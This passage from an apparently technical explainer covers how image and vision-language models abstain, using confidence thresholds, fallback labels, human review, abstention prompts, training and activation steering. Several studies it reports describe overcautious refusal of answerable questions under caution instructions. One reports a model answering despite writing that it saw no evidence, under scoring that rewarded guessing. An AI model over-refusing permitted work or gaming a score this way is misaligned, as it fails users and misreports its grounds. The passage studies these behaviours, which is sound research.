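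A related method tests whether a picture is known. It calculates the share of known pictures that score as low as the new one or lower, counting the new one itself, and rejects the new picture if that share is 5% or less. This guarantees that the system rejects no more than 5% of known pictures on average. Like the FPR95 threshold, it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many unknown pictures the system accepts. That guarantee would require a labelled sample that includes unknown pictures like those the system will later receive.

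### Giving a less specific name

A system that can't identify the kind of bird in a picture may still be able to label it "bird". If the names form a hierarchy, the probability of a general name is the sum of the probabilities of the specific names under it. Suppose "Siamese cat" is missing from the list, and a picture of one gets 45% for "Persian cat", 30% for "Egyptian cat" and 20% for "tiger cat". None of these names reaches a 90% threshold, but "cat" passes it with 95% and is correct.

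A vague answer is less useful than a specific one, so it also carries a penalty. With penalties of 0.3 for vagueness, 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, answering "cat" with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected penalty of 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8, which is slightly better than abstaining. If the penalty for vagueness is 0.6, as it might be in a register of breeds, the total rises to 1.1 and abstaining is better.

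This fallback works only if the model is unsure which specific name applies. When an unlisted Siamese gets 96% for "Persian cat", nothing triggers the fallback to "cat". The probabilities are also still limited to the closed list, so if every name on it is an animal, "animal" always gets 100%, even for a teapot. The system therefore still needs a separate check for unknown inputs. Things that CLIP represents similarly can also be far apart in a biological hierarchy. For the husky in the shark costume, the most specific name that covers both a dog and a shark is little more informative than "animal".

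### Passing the case on

A system can send an input to a person instead of leaving it unanswered. If a review costs $d$, an error costs $e$ and the reviewer is wrong with probability $r$, the expected cost of sending the input is $d+re$. With a review cost of 1, an error cost of 10 and a reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time, this is 1.4. The system should then answer by itself only when its own expected error cost is below 1.4, which means it must be more than 86% likely to be right.

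But a reviewer can correct only the cases the system sends for review. In Hu and colleagues' near-OOD tests, even the online prototypes accepted about 53% of unknown pictures at the usual threshold, so no reviewer would see those. When unknown inputs are rare, most of the pictures sent for review are known ones rejected by mistake.

The second opinion can also come from another model. If that model chooses from the same list of names, the correct name is missing for both, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A generative model without a list might write "zebra". A system could save computing time by running it only on the images that CLIP rejects, but the images that CLIP confidently misclassifies would again never reach it.

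A robot can abstain by asking the user a question, such as which of two cups to fetch. Current models rarely abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on robot tasks that they should not simply carry out. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B least often, in 9.2%. On average, the models abstained most often when the object named in the task was missing (41.3%) and almost never when the instruction could refer to several objects (2.6%). Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, and more reasoning effort reduced abstention.

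### Telling a generative model to abstain

Whether a generative model abstains depends heavily on whether the prompt raises the possibility. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this with a benchmark of ordinary photographs, half of them paired with questions that can't be answered from the image, mostly because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. In one test the models got only the image and the question, while in the other they had to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

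| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, no hint | Unanswerable questions identified, when asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted, when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The models usually answered unanswerable questions when given no hint, although most could identify them when asked. Asking first would lead Claude Haiku 4.5 to abstain too often, because it also judged more than 60% of the answerable questions unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini did well on both kinds of question.

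A strongly worded instruction has a similar effect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared a standard abstention clause with an extreme one. With the extreme clause, what appears to be accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 1.2% to 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 4.9% to 37.2% for GPT-5. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by one point for Claude and 6.5 points for GPT-5.

Scoring can also discourage abstaining. If abstaining is penalized as much as an error, the cost rule's limit is zero and a guess is always worth making. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explore a space and then answer questions about it, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. In 37.4% of its runs, Claude Opus wrote that it had never seen a relevant object but answered anyway. It declined no questions and got the highest score for active exploration.

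A high abstention rate isn't enough, as the other models in that study show. GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions and came closest to the ideal of declining only when it had not found the evidence. GLM-4.6V declined about 30% of answerable questions whether or not it had found the evidence, and Kimi-VL declined more often when the evidence was in view.

### Training a model to decide first

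He and Chen also trained models to use what they can already judge. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a one-letter decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before it writes its reasoning and its reply. The decision combines two estimates:

$$P(\text{A}) = \alpha P_{\text{activations}}(\text{A}) + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{letter}}(\text{A})$$

The first comes from a linear classifier on the activations of the model's later layers, much like the probes for unused knowledge described earlier. The second is the model's probability of writing A rather than U. The program inserts A if the total is at least 50%, and U otherwise. One part of the training pushes the scores of the two letters apart. Another makes the correct reasoning and reply less likely after the wrong letter, so the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway.

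Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions on the 300 test questions from 56.7% to 86.3%. The trained model declined 129 of the 150 unanswerable questions, up from 20 before training. It also declined 20 of the 150 answerable ones, all of which the original model had answered. Simply training the model on short replies such as "I cannot answer" led it to decline only 28% of the unanswerable questions. Scores on three ordinary tests of visual understanding changed by less than half a point.

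A system can correctly decide whether to answer or abstain and still give an incorrect reply. A competing method that inserts a fixed apology made the right decision 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies contained a correct answer or a correct reason for abstaining.

The gains mostly do not transfer to other benchmarks. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, a set of questions altered so that the picture no longer answers them. Both tests contain roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so these results are only a little better than chance.

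He and Chen suspect that earlier benchmarks contain clues to whether a question is solvable. They trained a small classifier on only the text of Miyai and colleagues' deleted-option questions, and it distinguished solvable from unsolvable versions with 99.8% accuracy. A model trained on such questions could therefore learn to detect traces of the editing. This matters less when researchers use the questions only for testing, as Miyai and colleagues did.

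### Steering instead of training

*Dr. No* leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. From a separate set of questions, the method finds the features that are most active when the model correctly abstains and those most active when it correctly answers. While the model processes a new prompt, the program changes the activations $h$ to

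$$h + g\,\alpha\left(\sum_{j\in \text{abstain}} d_j - \sum_{j\in \text{answer}} d_j\right)$$

where the $d_j$ are the directions of three features of each kind and $\alpha$ is the strength. The factor $g$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstention features are already active, so that answerable questions get less of a push.

The table compares this with simpler methods on LLaVA-1.6-7B. The last three columns give Miyai and colleagues' dual accuracy, which requires the model to answer the original question correctly and decline to answer the altered one.

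| Method | UNK-VQA, answerable | UNK-VQA, unanswerable | Missing option | Unrelated options | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Threshold on the answer's probability | 31.1% | 44.8% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Steering and prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

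On UNK-VQA, the prompt makes the model refuse almost everything, while steering loses six points on answerable questions and gains 17 on unanswerable ones. But steering falls furthest behind the simpler methods when the correct option is missing, the case closest to an unlisted zebra. There, a plain threshold on the probability of the written answer works best, although it cuts accuracy on the original questions from 81.1% to 61.6%. *Dr. No* suggests that steering may do worse here because the features respond to a mismatch between picture, question and options, and a question with only its correct option removed still makes sense.

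### Too little abstention and too much

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models abstain on the right questions. They rendered 3D rooms and placed an object in front of the target, the object the question asks about. They usually counted a question as unanswerable if less than 5% of the target was visible. Every question offered "Cannot determine" as an option. In the table, precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the 22% of questions that were unanswerable.

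| Model | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 9% |

No model exceeded 55% on both measures. GPT-4o abstained on the most unanswerable questions, but more than half of its abstentions were on answerable ones. GPT-5-mini almost never abstained. The result was the same in a second test, where the camera angle made the smaller of two objects look larger. That test is less clear-cut because a model could still work out the right answer from the picture.

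A prompt that made the models check whether the target was visible and the viewpoint reliable increased correct abstentions but reduced correct answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 8.4% to 30.4% on unanswerable questions and fell from 66.2% to 54.7% on answerable ones. In a thousand questions, that is about 48 more correct abstentions and 90 fewer correct answers. If all the lost answers became abstentions and nothing else changed, the prompt would be worthwhile when an error is more than about three times as bad as an abstention. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 3.3 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6.4 on answerable ones, an error would have to be about eight times as bad.

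Fine-tuning avoided the trade-off on hidden objects. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on new scenes from 53.1% to 74.6% for answerable questions and from 69.3% to 94.7% for unanswerable ones. With misleading camera angles, however, the tuned model mostly learned to abstain, doing so 86.2% of the time and answering correctly 13.8% of the time. A second view of the two objects helped more in these cases, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct answers from 25% to 51% in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

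Telling a model to be cautious can also make it withhold answers that the picture supports. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained without the instruction, but with it abstained on 28% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

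To find out what the withheld answers would have been, they subtracted a direction associated with refusal from the activations, while leaving the instruction in place. The table shows the shares of right, withheld and wrong answers before and after the subtraction. VQA-v2 and GQA contain general questions about pictures, and POPE contains questions about whether an object is present.

| Model and test | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
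|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |

Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models still have the visual evidence when they refuse. Phi-3-Vision's results on POPE support this, since right answers increased and wrong ones didn't. For Qwen3-VL on the same test, right answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so the recovered answers were no better than guesses, and withholding them was reasonable. On VQA-v2, about 78% of the recovered answers were right. Withholding those answers is a loss for a user who can tolerate some mistakes, but 78% is still below the 80% accuracy needed to justify answering for a user who considers an error five times as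 bad as an abstention.
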